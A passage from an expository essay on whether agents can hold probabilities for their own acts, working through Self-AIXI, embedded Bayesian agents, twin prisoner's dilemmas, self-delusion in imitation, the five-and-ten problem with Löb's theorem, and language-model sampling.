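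Kim and Lee also show that an agent can do well without predicting its own acts. Their main agent, AIQI, has no model of its policy or of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each act, learning from the rewards that followed earlier ones, and usually takes the act with the highest prediction. In the example, it would learn how much reward tends to follow L. That amount already reflects how it behaves afterwards, but AIQI has no probability for any later act. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI also comes close to the optimum, given an assumption like the one about Self-AIXI's own policy. Self-AIXI's predictions of its own acts, though useful, are therefore only one of several ways to design such an agent.

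### Experiments in five small games

Catt and colleagues tested a rough approximation of Self-AIXI against an approximation of AIXI. Both used the same method to predict the environment and simulated 500 possible futures before each act. Within these simulations, the AIXI version chose the agent's later acts uniformly at random, while the Self-AIXI version used a predictor that learned from the agent's own record. Each agent played each game once for 10,000 steps, and the table gives its average reward per step over the last 2,000.

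| Game | AIXI approximation | Self-AIXI approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Catt and colleagues report that the Self-AIXI version did better in the first three games, with no significant difference in the other two, which are easier. There was only one run per game, so luck could account for part of the gap. The AIXI version was also easier to beat because random play is a poor prediction of what a competent agent will do. In the example, an agent that relied on that prediction would value L at 0.5 and take R. The AIXI version can also reach optimal play in these games with more data and computation, so the benefit of the self-model was faster learning.

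## Agents that predict their actions and their surroundings in one model

Self-AIXI learns about itself from its acts and, separately, about its environment from what follows them. This separation loses information when the environment contains other agents of the same kind. Two copies of one program tend to act alike, so a copy that cooperates has some evidence that the other will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues designed the *embedded Bayesian agent* to use such evidence. It predicts its own acts and its surroundings with a single model, so its acts can change its predictions about its surroundings.

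### One mixture over universes

The agent's hypotheses are *universes*. A universe λ gives a probability to every sequence of acts and percepts, so it describes the agent together with everything the agent deals with. After a history h, it gives a probability λ(a | h) to the agent's doing a, and a probability λ(e | h, a) to the percept e that follows. The agent averages the universes using weights w, which express how probable it thinks each one is:

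ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) λ(a | h), where the sum runs over universes λ.

This average is the agent's self-model, its credence that its next act will be a. When it acts, it reweights the universes:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

The agent predicts the next percept with the new weights, then reweights the universes again when the percept arrives. Self-AIXI's update on its own acts has the same form and divisor, but it changes only the weights of policies. Here the weights belong to whole universes, so an act that raises the probability of one description of the agent also raises the probability of everything else in that universe.

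If the self-model assigns probability 0 to the act *a*, the update divides by zero, and the agent has no prediction of what would follow *a*. An agent with separate models avoids this because its environment model takes the act as given, whatever probability the self-model assigned to it. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the mixture to give every possible history a positive probability, which they call a *grain of uncertainty*. Including one universe with uniformly random acts and percepts is enough.

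The main version of the agent plans ahead without limit. It uses its predictions of percepts given acts to work out which policy would earn the most reward, without using the self-model. Another version, which needs less computation, optimises only the present act and, like Self-AIXI, relies on the self-model to predict later ones. The two versions agree when there is only one choice to make.

### Cooperating against the forecast

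In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Each player then earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Now suppose the agent's opponent is a twin running the same program, and the agent considers two universes. In the friendly universe, the agent and its twin each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the hostile universe each cooperates with probability 0.1. If the agent gives the friendly universe a weight of 0.2, its credence that it will cooperate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Before choosing, it works out what it would learn from each act.

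| Act | Weight of the friendly universe, given the act | Probability that the twin cooperates | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.692 | 0.654 | 1.96 |
| Defect | 0.027 | 0.122 | 1.49 |

The 0.692 is 0.2 × 0.9 divided by 0.26, and the 1.96 is 3 × 0.654. Defecting is worth 5 × 0.122 + 1 × 0.878 = 1.49, so the agent cooperates, although it had considered defecting nearly three times as likely.

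An agent that updates causally treats its choice as an intervention, which gives it no evidence about a twin it cannot influence. It leaves the weights at 0.2 and 0.8 and expects the twin to cooperate with probability 0.26 whichever action it chooses. Cooperating is then worth 0.78 and defecting 2.04, so it defects. Meulemans and colleagues prefer evidential updating because it makes cooperation between similar agents possible. They also think it fits today's predictive models, including language models, which estimate what tends to follow what and cannot easily represent an intervention.

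The agent's credence in its own act does not explain why it cooperates. Suppose it still gives a weight of 0.2 to being friendly and 0.2 to having a friendly opponent, but treats the two as independent. There are now four universes, with weights of 0.04 (both friendly), 0.16 (only the agent friendly), 0.16 (only the opponent friendly) and 0.64 (neither). The self-model still gives cooperation a probability of 0.26. By cooperating, the agent would still learn that it is probably friendly, but it would learn nothing about its opponent, so it defects.

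Meulemans and colleagues call the first sort of belief *coupled* and the second *decoupled*. They prove that an embedded agent with decoupled beliefs behaves exactly like one with separate models. They measure the coupling in a universe by dividing its weight by the product of its policy's weight and its environment's weight, then taking the logarithm. For the friendly universe, the ratio is 0.2/(0.2 × 0.2) = 5. When the beliefs are decoupled, the ratio is 1, so its logarithm is 0.

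They expect coupled beliefs to be more accurate in general, since agents often share an origin or have solved the same problem. They also appeal to Occam's razor. The description of a universe with two copies of one program is about half as long as that of a universe with two different programs of similar complexity, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives the first universe a higher probability.

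### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, argue that a model which treats its own acts as evidence will delude itself. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances of either arrangement. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, which don't include what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

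Now the model has to choose in the expert's place without knowing where the prize is. It samples an act from its own prediction, which gives each box a probability of one half, and suppose it draws box 1. If it conditions on this act, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(prize in box 1 | opens box 1) = (0.5 × 1) / 0.5 = 1.

In the model's experience, nobody opens box 1 unless the prize is there, so when it draws box 1, it becomes certain of finding the prize, although the true probability is one half. If it had drawn box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2.

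Their remedy is Ortega and Braun's rule of treating the act as an intervention. The model chose without knowing where the prize was, so it opens box 1 with the same probability Q wherever the prize is. Q therefore cancels in Bayes' rule, which gives (0.5 × Q)/(0.5 × Q + 0.5 × Q) = 0.5.

The delusion doesn't favour either box, so it harms the agent only when there is another option. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the frog −1, and the agent may walk away with 0.3. An agent that conditions on its act values either box at 1 and opens one, for an average reward of 0. An agent that intervenes values each box at 0 and walks away. The agent that conditions also wouldn't give up any reward to look inside a box first.

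Ortega and colleagues show the delusion building up over time in a simulation with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Their model imitated this expert for twenty rounds without being told which machine was best. When it conditioned on its own acts, it settled on the best machine in one of three runs and mostly played inferior ones in the other two. When it treated its acts as interventions, it tried more machines early on and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs.

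The arithmetic makes this result unsurprising, though six runs alone would prove little. Suppose the model first plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Conditioning on the play raises its credence that machine 3 is the best from 0.2 to 0.6, and the loss lowers it only to 0.33, so the model ends up more confident in machine 3 than it was before the play. If it treats the play as an intervention, the loss lowers its credence from 0.2 to 0.077. When the model conditions, each losing play on machine 3 doubles the odds that machine 3, rather than any given rival, is the best, because the play multiplies those odds by 6 and the loss divides them by only 3. In the run where the model settled on machine 3, that machine paid out on 5 of 19 plays.

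Engineers who build controllers and reinforcement learners usually avoid this mistake without thinking about it because, as Ortega and colleagues explain, they leave the agent out of the probabilistic model. An act has no probability in such a model and only selects which distribution of outcomes applies. Spohn recommended nearly the same thing in 1977, and the prize-or-frog problem gives an engineering reason for it that he did not use.

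Conditioning and intervening give the same answer if the model can see where the prize is, and nearly the same answer when observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Conditioning would also be correct if opening a box determined where the prize was. An agent therefore has to know the causal structure to intervene properly, and records of an expert's choices do not provide that knowledge.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method for cases where the expert is available. The model samples an act and continues from there, but training scores it on the probability it gave to the act the expert would have chosen. The probability it gives each act is therefore a forecast of what a better-informed agent would do in its position. The model also uses these probabilities as its policy, but they are not act credences, because they are about the expert's act.

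### When the true universe is among the hypotheses

The theory of embedded agents offers a reply to the prize-or-frog problem, in which every hypothesis the model has describes an expert who knows where the prize is. None describes the model's actual universe, in which an ignorant agent opens a box. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if a mixture of hypotheses gives positive weight to the true universe, including the agent's own way of choosing, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge to the truth, both for the agent's acts and for what follows them.

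Suppose the prize-or-frog problem repeats, with the prize placed afresh each time. The agent gives a weight of 0.8 to an informed universe, in which the opened box holds the prize nine times out of ten, and 0.2 to an ignorant universe, in which the choice is random and unrelated to the prize. The ignorant universe is the true one, so the agent is deluded at first when it expects the prize with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Each prize then multiplies the odds on the informed universe by 1.8, and each frog multiplies them by 0.2. After five prizes and five frogs, the agent puts its chance of a prize at 0.51. The frogs have almost removed the delusion, even though the agent kept conditioning on its acts. An agent that plays only once gets no such correction, because the theorem is about the long run.

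In the twin example, the two programs always make the same move, but in both of the agent's universes the players choose independently. Both universes are therefore false, and the agent never learns this even if the game repeats. Suppose it cares only about the current round and learns afterwards what its twin did. In the first round both cooperate. Each act of cooperation was nine times as probable in the friendly universe as in the hostile one, so the odds of friendly to hostile rise from 1 : 4 to 81 : 4. The self-model now gives cooperation a probability of 0.86. But the agent is so confident of a friendly twin that even if it defected, it would expect the twin to cooperate with probability 0.65. Defecting is worth 3.62 and cooperating 2.69, so both defect, which returns the odds to 1 : 4. The programs alternate between cooperating and defecting forever, and in every round the self-model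 gives the higher probability to the act that the agent does not take.

Meulemans and colleagues give an example with better hypotheses. The agent has prior credence α that its opponent follows an identical policy, and credence 1 − α that the opponent's policy was drawn independently from the same collection of deterministic policies. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so defecting gains the agent 1 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's cooperation is worth 2 to the agent. The agent therefore cooperates when its credence that the opponent is a copy is above one half. If both have defected in every round so far, that credence is α/(α + (1 − α)m), where m is the prior probability that a policy from the collection would have defected every time.

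Suppose that 5% of the policies, by prior weight, always defect against a defector, and that each round of defection rules out half of the rest. If α is 0.1, the agent's credence that it faces a copy starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.17, 0.28, 0.40 and just above 0.50 after one, two, three and four rounds. Both agents defect four times and then cooperate for good. If α were below 0.048, they would defect forever. In both cases the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, and their forecasts of their own actions become accurate.

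But this reply covers only acts that the agent takes. Suppose α is 0.6, so that the agent cooperates from the start, and its opponent is a simple program that always cooperates. The two always make the same move, so the agent grows more and more confident that it faces a copy. One of its hypotheses is a universe in which both players always cooperate, and this hypothesis predicts the record perfectly. The agent is wrong about what would happen if it defected, and since it never defects, nothing corrects the mistake. It earns 2 per round, while a causal agent would defect and earn 3. Against a real copy, though, the causal agent would earn 1 per round and the evidential agent 2.

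Meulemans and colleagues recognise this as a form of the dogmatic beliefs that can trap Self-AIXI. An embedded agent can hold such a belief just by taking any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. They prove that any deterministic policies, however poor, are optimal under some beliefs of this kind that experience never contradicts. An agent with separate models can fall into an equivalent trap if it believes that departures *cause* low rewards. It can even come to cooperate with a twin because it falsely believes that its environment copies its moves. We therefore can't tell from an agent's choices whether it treats its act as evidence or is mistaken about what its act causes.

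### Joint AIXI

The reply depends entirely on the agent's hypotheses including its own way of choosing. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent, *Joint AIXI*, whose hypotheses don't include this. It has a universal mixture over whole sequences of acts and percepts, which includes every distribution that a computer can approximate from below. It plans optimally using the mixture's predictions of percepts given acts. As in the embedded agent, its acts shift the weights of its hypotheses, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as a kind of evidential decision theory. But optimal planning makes the agent harder to compute than any hypothesis in its mixture, so no hypothesis describes a universe that contains it.

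Little is known in general about which acts such an agent would produce, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the acts. In their very simple environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They prove that for some sequence of acts, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the whole record of rewards falls to zero. AIXI's usual mixture takes the acts as given and includes the hypothesis that the reward equals the act, so it keeps the probability of the record above a fixed positive number, whatever the acts are.

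The failure arises partly because some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If one rescales them to add up to 1, the mixture learns to predict any deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the acts. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the same holds for random environments, and whether joint AIXI would ever choose the acts that defeat the unscaled mixture. Their theorem shows that the guarantee can fail when the mixture doesn't include the true universe, but not that the agent deludes itself in practice.

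They also define a mixture that lies between the causal and evidential approaches. A hypothesis in it may treat an act as evidence about what follows, but the weights of the hypotheses change only with how well they predicted percepts. In the twin example, the agent's choice would depend on how the hypotheses are divided. If the friendly and hostile universes are two hypotheses, the act doesn't change their weights and the agent defects. If one hypothesis blends them in proportions of 0.2 and 0.8, the agent conditions on its act within that hypothesis and cooperates. The universal version contains hypotheses of both kinds.

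Reflective oracles, which put Self-AIXI's policy into its own mixture, also let an agent with one model include a universe containing itself among its hypotheses. This works because an agent that plans by consulting such an oracle is no harder to compute than hypotheses that consult it too. Meulemans and colleagues build a universal embedded agent in this way. They also construct the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers queries about the predictions of a mixture over programs that may consult the inductor. However, all agents that use it must have the same prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

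### Are credences conditional on acts enough?

Levi's ban allows an agent to have probabilities for other events conditional on its options. For example, the embedded agent gives its twin's cooperation a probability of 0.654 if it cooperates itself and 0.122 if it defects. The agent needs only these two probabilities and the payoffs to choose. If we raise its credence that it will cooperate from 0.26 to 0.9 and leave the two conditional credences unchanged, the expected payoff is still 1.96 for cooperating and 1.49 for defecting. If we instead decouple its beliefs, its credence that it will cooperate stays at 0.26, but it chooses to defect.

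The update divides by the 0.26 only to make the weights add up to 1, so the agent can reach the 0.654 by using odds instead. Given that it cooperates, the odds on the friendly universe against the hostile one are 0.18:0.08, or 9:4, and given that it defects they are 0.02:0.72, or 1:36. An agent that stored only 9:4 and 1:36 would calculate the same expected rewards, and nobody could recover the 0.26 from those numbers. After it cooperates, the 9:4 odds are also all it needs to learn from the twin's response. This weakens the earlier argument that Self-AIXI's credence in its present act is useful for learning, because odds between its policies would work equally well.

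So credences conditional on acts are enough for choosing, and Spohn is right that the embedded agent's credence in its present act is idle. But the embedded agent would lose more than Self-AIXI by giving up that credence. Suppose the friendly universe has a weight of 0.2 overall, 0.692 given that the agent cooperates and 0.027 given that it defects. The agent's probability of cooperating must then be 0.26, since no other value averages the two conditional weights to 0.2. To have no credence in its act, the agent must give up its overall weights for the universes while it deliberates, and with them its overall credence that the twin will cooperate. Self-AIXI would only have had to suspend its opinion of its own policy. Hájek's traveller could have no credence that his wife would worry, but he was choosing something that would cause the worry. The twin is making its own decision in another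 room, and it is strange that the agent should have to lose its view of what the twin will do merely because it is deciding what to do itself.

The strangeness doesn't lead to worse decisions. Suppose the agent can buy or sell a small ticket on the *twin's* cooperation when it makes its own choice. Its betting rate is 0.654, because it values the ticket on the basis that it will itself cooperate. Its rate for a small ticket on its own cooperation is 1, as Levi calculated. It wouldn't use 0.26 as its betting rate for either ticket.

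The act credence still matters when it is exactly zero, a case that the grain of uncertainty rules out but Levi's weak thesis allows. Meulemans and colleagues also have a way to handle certainty, called a *conditional completion*. Suppose the agent is certain that both it and its twin will cooperate. We can approach this certainty through a series of models in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. As ε shrinks to zero, so does the probability that the agent defects, but the probability that the twin defects *given* that the agent does stays at 1. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 3, so the agent cooperates.

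If ε is instead the small probability that the agent defects alone, the series still ends in certainty that both will cooperate, but defecting is now worth 5. So when an agent is certain of its act, its unconditional credences do not determine what it should do, and it also needs separate conditional credences. Meulemans and colleagues use this construction to define equilibria between embedded agents, an idea they took partly from Spohn's later work on games in which one player's act can be evidence about another's.

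## An agent that can prove what it will do from its own source code

The embedded agent always has some uncertainty about its own act, but a deterministic program that can read its own code might, with enough work, prove what it will do next, because its next act follows from the code. Researchers in *agent foundations*, who study what it takes for something to be an agent, have examined such programs since about 2011. Many of these researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes the self-reference as that of an algorithm that "considers its own output as part of the universe".

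Slepnev (2011) describes one version of this agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks what would follow if its algorithm chose a given act or policy. The universe is a computer program that contains the agent's program, and the agent has the code of both. It reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. For each act a, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take a, I get u", and it takes the act with the highest proven u. The agent has no probabilities and is certain of whatever it has proved.

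### Five dollars or ten

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) describes an agent that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If its search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes the five, even though it would receive whichever bill it took.

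The problem comes from the meaning of "if" in standard logic, where "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. If the agent in fact takes the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars" are both true.

This would be harmless if the agent had to know that it was taking the five before it could prove such things, since it has no reason to take the five. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, removes that safeguard. We would like to believe "if P has a proof, then P is true" for every statement P, but Löb showed that a system like Peano arithmetic can prove this only when it can also prove P itself. So if the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, P has a proof.

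In the following argument, P is the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent searches long enough to find it.
2. Because 5 is greater than 0, the agent's program takes the five.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the agent and the universe, so the agent's system can prove this.
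6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and the agent never proves anything false. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More thought will not correct it, and neither will experience, because the agent never takes the ten and sees the result.

### When the spurious proof wins

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, since it takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. An agent that looks for any proofs about payoffs, shortest first, takes the ten here, because "if I take the ten, I get 10" is easy to prove. This depends on the universe being simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev points out that if the universe runs a long computation before giving the payoff for the better act, the proof of that payoff gets longer, while the spurious proof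 stays about the same length because it doesn't need to include the computation.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) traces the failure to the agent's knowledge of its own search order. Suppose an agent tests possible payoffs for each act one at a time, records the first it can prove, and starts with 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. If the system could prove that the agent will not take the ten, "if I take the ten, I get 0" would follow at once, so the agent would record 5 and 0 and take the five. The system can therefore prove that if there is a proof that the agent will not take the ten, then it will not take the ten. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves that the agent will not take the ten. This reasoning requires the agent to know the order in which it tests payoffs. If it worked for any order, the agent could also prove that it will take the ten, and its system would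 contradict itself.

Real programs cannot search every possible proof, but limited computing power does not guarantee safety. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources.

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, observes that the problem affects only agents that compare acts. An agent that is content with 7 dollars needs only a proof that if it takes a certain act, it gets at least 7. It then takes that act, so the condition is true and it does get at least 7. However, such an agent may miss a better option. With a threshold of 4 dollars, it might take the five instead of the ten. An agent that keeps a fallback act and abandons it only for something provably better is comparing acts again, and it can be misled by a spurious proof that the fallback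 is worthless.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed the best-known fix. Before it looks for any payoffs, the agent checks whether its system proves that the agent will not take some act. If so, the agent takes that act immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

The rule never fires if the agent's system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, because firing would make one of its theorems false. But the rule still changes what the system can prove. If the system proved both "if I take the ten, I get 10" and "if I take the ten, I get 0", it would also prove that the agent does not take the ten, and the rule would then make the agent take it. A sound system therefore proves only the correct payoff for each act, and the agent takes the ten. Slepnev shows that the same agent leaves the small prize in Newcomb's problem,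 where the predictor fills the boxes by running the agent's code.

Benson-Tilsen proves that for agents that test payoffs in a known order, the only search order that guarantees the best result is one equivalent to the chicken rule. The agent has to test the highest possible payoff first for every act. If it had proved that it would not take some act, that act would get the top score, so no such proof can exist.

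The rule requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether a statement has a proof. As Benson-Tilsen remarks, the rule also works by undermining the agent's knowledge of itself. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. The agent might prove from brain scans that it will picture 5 before it proves anything about its choice. If it took the ten, it would picture 10, which contradicts that proof, and any payoff follows from a contradiction. The post concludes that the chicken rule does not help, because the agent never directly proves anything about its act. That seems wrong for an agent with an oracle. A proof that taking the ten leads to a contradiction is a proof that the agent will not take the ten, so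 the rule applies. The objection does work against agents with limited searches, which may find the spurious payoff before they prove that they will not take the ten. It also shows that the rule requires the agent to be unable to prove any fact about itself that would settle its choice, including which number it is about to picture.

### Trying acts at random

Another repair is to make the agent explore, as Kim and Lee did with Self-AIXI. If the agent picks a bill at random one time in ten, it takes the ten with probability 0.95 and averages 9.75 dollars instead of 10, but over many rounds it learns what each bill pays. For this to work, the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent too sure of its act should take a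 different one, which is close to the chicken rule with probabilities in place of proofs.

An agent can be uncertain about its own act and still make this mistake. In their example, an agent is confident that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The same mistake can occur in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.001 to taking the ten, always because of such damage, and thinks that a damaged agent would lose the money nine times in ten. The expected value of taking the ten is then 1, so the agent takes the five. Its credence of 0.001 is therefore quite accurate.

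An agent that explores learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A randomly chosen theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or may not hold a single anomaly against the applicant. But the interviewer would not hire an applicant with a disposition to steal.

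Copies of the agent raise a similar problem, discussed below Slepnev's post. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose two copies usually defect, and each cooperates at random with probability 0.05. If they draw their random numbers separately, a copy that finds itself cooperating still expects the other to defect, so cooperating is worth 0.15 to it and defecting 1.20. If both use the same draw, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. The repair therefore gives copies a reason to cooperate only if their random choices are correlated, which is not very realistic.

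### Probabilities for unproven mathematics

Standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and what a deterministic program outputs, given its code, is a logical truth. An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own code is therefore already certain of its act, even if it uses ordinary probabilities instead of proofs. Evaluating any other act then requires dividing by zero, which the grain of uncertainty was meant to prevent.

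The remaining repair is to let the agent be uncertain about mathematics it has not worked out. A person who has not calculated the millionth digit of π can reasonably give probability 0.1 to the digit being 7, even though the answer is fixed. Similarly, an agent could give probability 0.8 to "my program outputs ten" and 0.2 to "my program outputs five", then compare what it expects given each output. Benson-Tilsen saw this as a possible way to reason coherently about a computation doing something other than what it does.

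An agent like this is not assumed to know all the consequences of its beliefs, and it needs a new theory of probability for statements it could in principle prove or disprove. If it knows too much about its own probabilities, it may still deduce that it will not take some act, and the probability of that act becomes 0. A probabilistic chicken rule makes the agent immediately take any act to which it assigns probability 0, but in one such framework the rule may guarantee each act only an infinitesimal probability. Even a positive probability does not ensure that the agent's expectations about the act are sensible, as the cosmic ray example shows.

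Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and constructs two that do not. Löb's theorem rests on three conditions. Roughly, the agent believes B whenever it believes both A and "if A then B", it believes that it believes whatever it believes, and it believes every theorem. A logic that lets the agent form sentences about its own beliefs must weaken at least one of these conditions to avoid the theorem.

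### What this does for Levi

Levi warned that certainty about one's own act would make the rule of choice empty, and the five-and-ten agent is an example of this. Once its system proves that it will not take the ten, it also proves that taking the ten pays 0, that taking the ten pays 10 and that taking the ten pays a million, so comparing the bills gives the agent no information. The agent has no human psychology, such as limited attention or weakness of will, that could explain the failure. The chicken rule comes very close to implementing Levi's weak thesis in code, since it ensures that the agent cannot rule out any of its options by proof.

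This support depends on how the agent evaluates its options. Certainty about its own act ruins the choice of an agent that supposes it takes an act and then draws conclusions from everything it believes, including which act it will take. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could instead ask what *any* program that output ten would receive. The answer is 10 even if the agent is certain that it will output five. The original version of Self-AIXI evaluates acts in much the same way, as Hieronymi's view would allow. But an agent that reasons this way no longer learns from its own choice what its copies will do, and MIRI's researchers wanted agents that could learn this.

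People have no such difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone who knows she will take the ten may reach an absurd conclusion about what would happen if she took the five, such as that she would have to be blind, but she still takes the ten. They don't explain how people manage this, and they don't expect real AI systems to fail by finding spurious proofs. They treat the problem as a sign that nobody understands how an agent inside the world should reason about acts it will not take.

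These examples do not support the strong thesis that an agent should have no probabilities for its own acts. The exploring agent can have a credence of 0.95 that it will take the ten, and the agent that is uncertain about mathematics can have one of 0.8. Both can choose well, but to do so they need to give every option a nonzero probability and have sensible expectations about each. The chicken-playing agent comes close to obeying the strong thesis, because it can prove neither that it will take the ten nor that it won't. But it has no probabilities for anything else either, so the lack isn't specific to its own acts. An onlooker who assumes that the agent's system is sound can prove that the agent will take the ten. The agent cannot use that assumption, because its system does not prove its own soundness.

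### Agents that defy predictions

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell argues that it is not always possible to predict what an agent will do if it is free to choose, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if it never chooses at random. Her claim is weaker than Levi's and Spohn's because it allows an agent to predict its own act accurately some of the time, but stronger because it also covers predictions by other people.

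Askell's example is a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 per cent accuracy. Bob, the contrarian of an earlier section, does the opposite of whatever he is told he will probably do. The machine predicts him well as long as he does not see the result, but then the researchers ask it what Bob will do if they show him its prediction. No answer can be right, so either the machine sometimes fails or Bob is not free to defy it. Askell compares this with two familiar paradoxes. People take the halting problem to show that no program can predict every program, but they usually conclude that a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather cannot succeed. She finds it much less plausible that Bob cannot rebel when others predict him, and she is willing to accept that some choices are unpredictable. When Bob predicts himself, she thinks one might defend the opposite answer,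 since he may be unable to avoid an accurate forecast between forming his intention and acting on it.

Under the chicken rule, the agent acts like Bob and defies its own proofs about what it will do. The original five-and-ten agent instead conforms to a proof about itself, and the proof's conclusion is true only because the agent conforms. Both cases depend on the prediction reaching the agent before it acts. Askell's argument therefore limits which forecasts can be accurate once the agent has them, but it gives no reason to think that a deliberating agent cannot have a probability for its own act.

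## A language model's probabilities over its next token

A language model has a probability for every token it might write next, unlike the proof-searching agent, which has no probabilities for its acts. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the calculation. A neural network takes the text so far and computes a score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities, as it did with the softmax agent's action values. A separate program, the sampler, draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The network then repeats the calculation on the longer text.

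Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the network gives probability 0.7 to "mat" and 0.3 to "chair", ignoring all other tokens. During training, the 0.7 is a forecast that the next token in the text is "mat", but when the model writes, it is the probability that the model itself will write "mat".

### From forecast to act

In *pretraining*, the first phase of training, developers give the network passages that people wrote and adjust it to make the actual next token more probable. They score it by the *log loss*, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. If "mat" comes next in 70 per cent of similar passages, the average loss is lowest, at 0.611, when the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.7. The loss is 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.765 at 0.9. Pretraining therefore pushes the probability towards the actual frequency, and the probability responds to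 evidence as a credence should. But it concerns what somebody else wrote, so the no-act-credence thesis does not cover it.

When a language model writes its own text instead of predicting another author's, its network still computes a probability of 0.7 for a word, and the sampler uses that probability to choose the next word. AlphaGo's developers kept training its network when it began to choose its own moves, but a language model can go from predicting text to writing it without any change to its network.

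The sampler also divides the logits by a temperature T, which the user can often set. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5, we square the probabilities to get 0.49 and 0.09, so the chance of "mat" is 0.49/0.58 = 0.845. At a temperature of 0, the sampler always takes the most probable token.

| Temperature | Network's probability for "mat" | Chance that the model writes "mat" | Chance that it writes "chair" |
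|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.604 | 0.396 |

The network does the same calculation in every row, because the temperature takes effect only after the network has produced the logits. Its 0.7 equals the chance of the act only at a temperature of 1. If the 0.7 were the network's credence about its own next word, a user could make it inaccurate by changing a setting that the network has no information about. At a temperature of 0.5, a forecast of 0.7 for the model's output has an average log loss of 0.488, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of 0.845.

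Even if we count the sampler as part of the agent, 0.845 is only a chance, like the softmax agent's 0.731, and not the agent's credence.

### Training for reward

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model by reinforcement learning. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) outlines a common method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and developers adjust the network to make highly rated answers more probable. Unlike pretraining, this training does not score the model's probabilities for accuracy.

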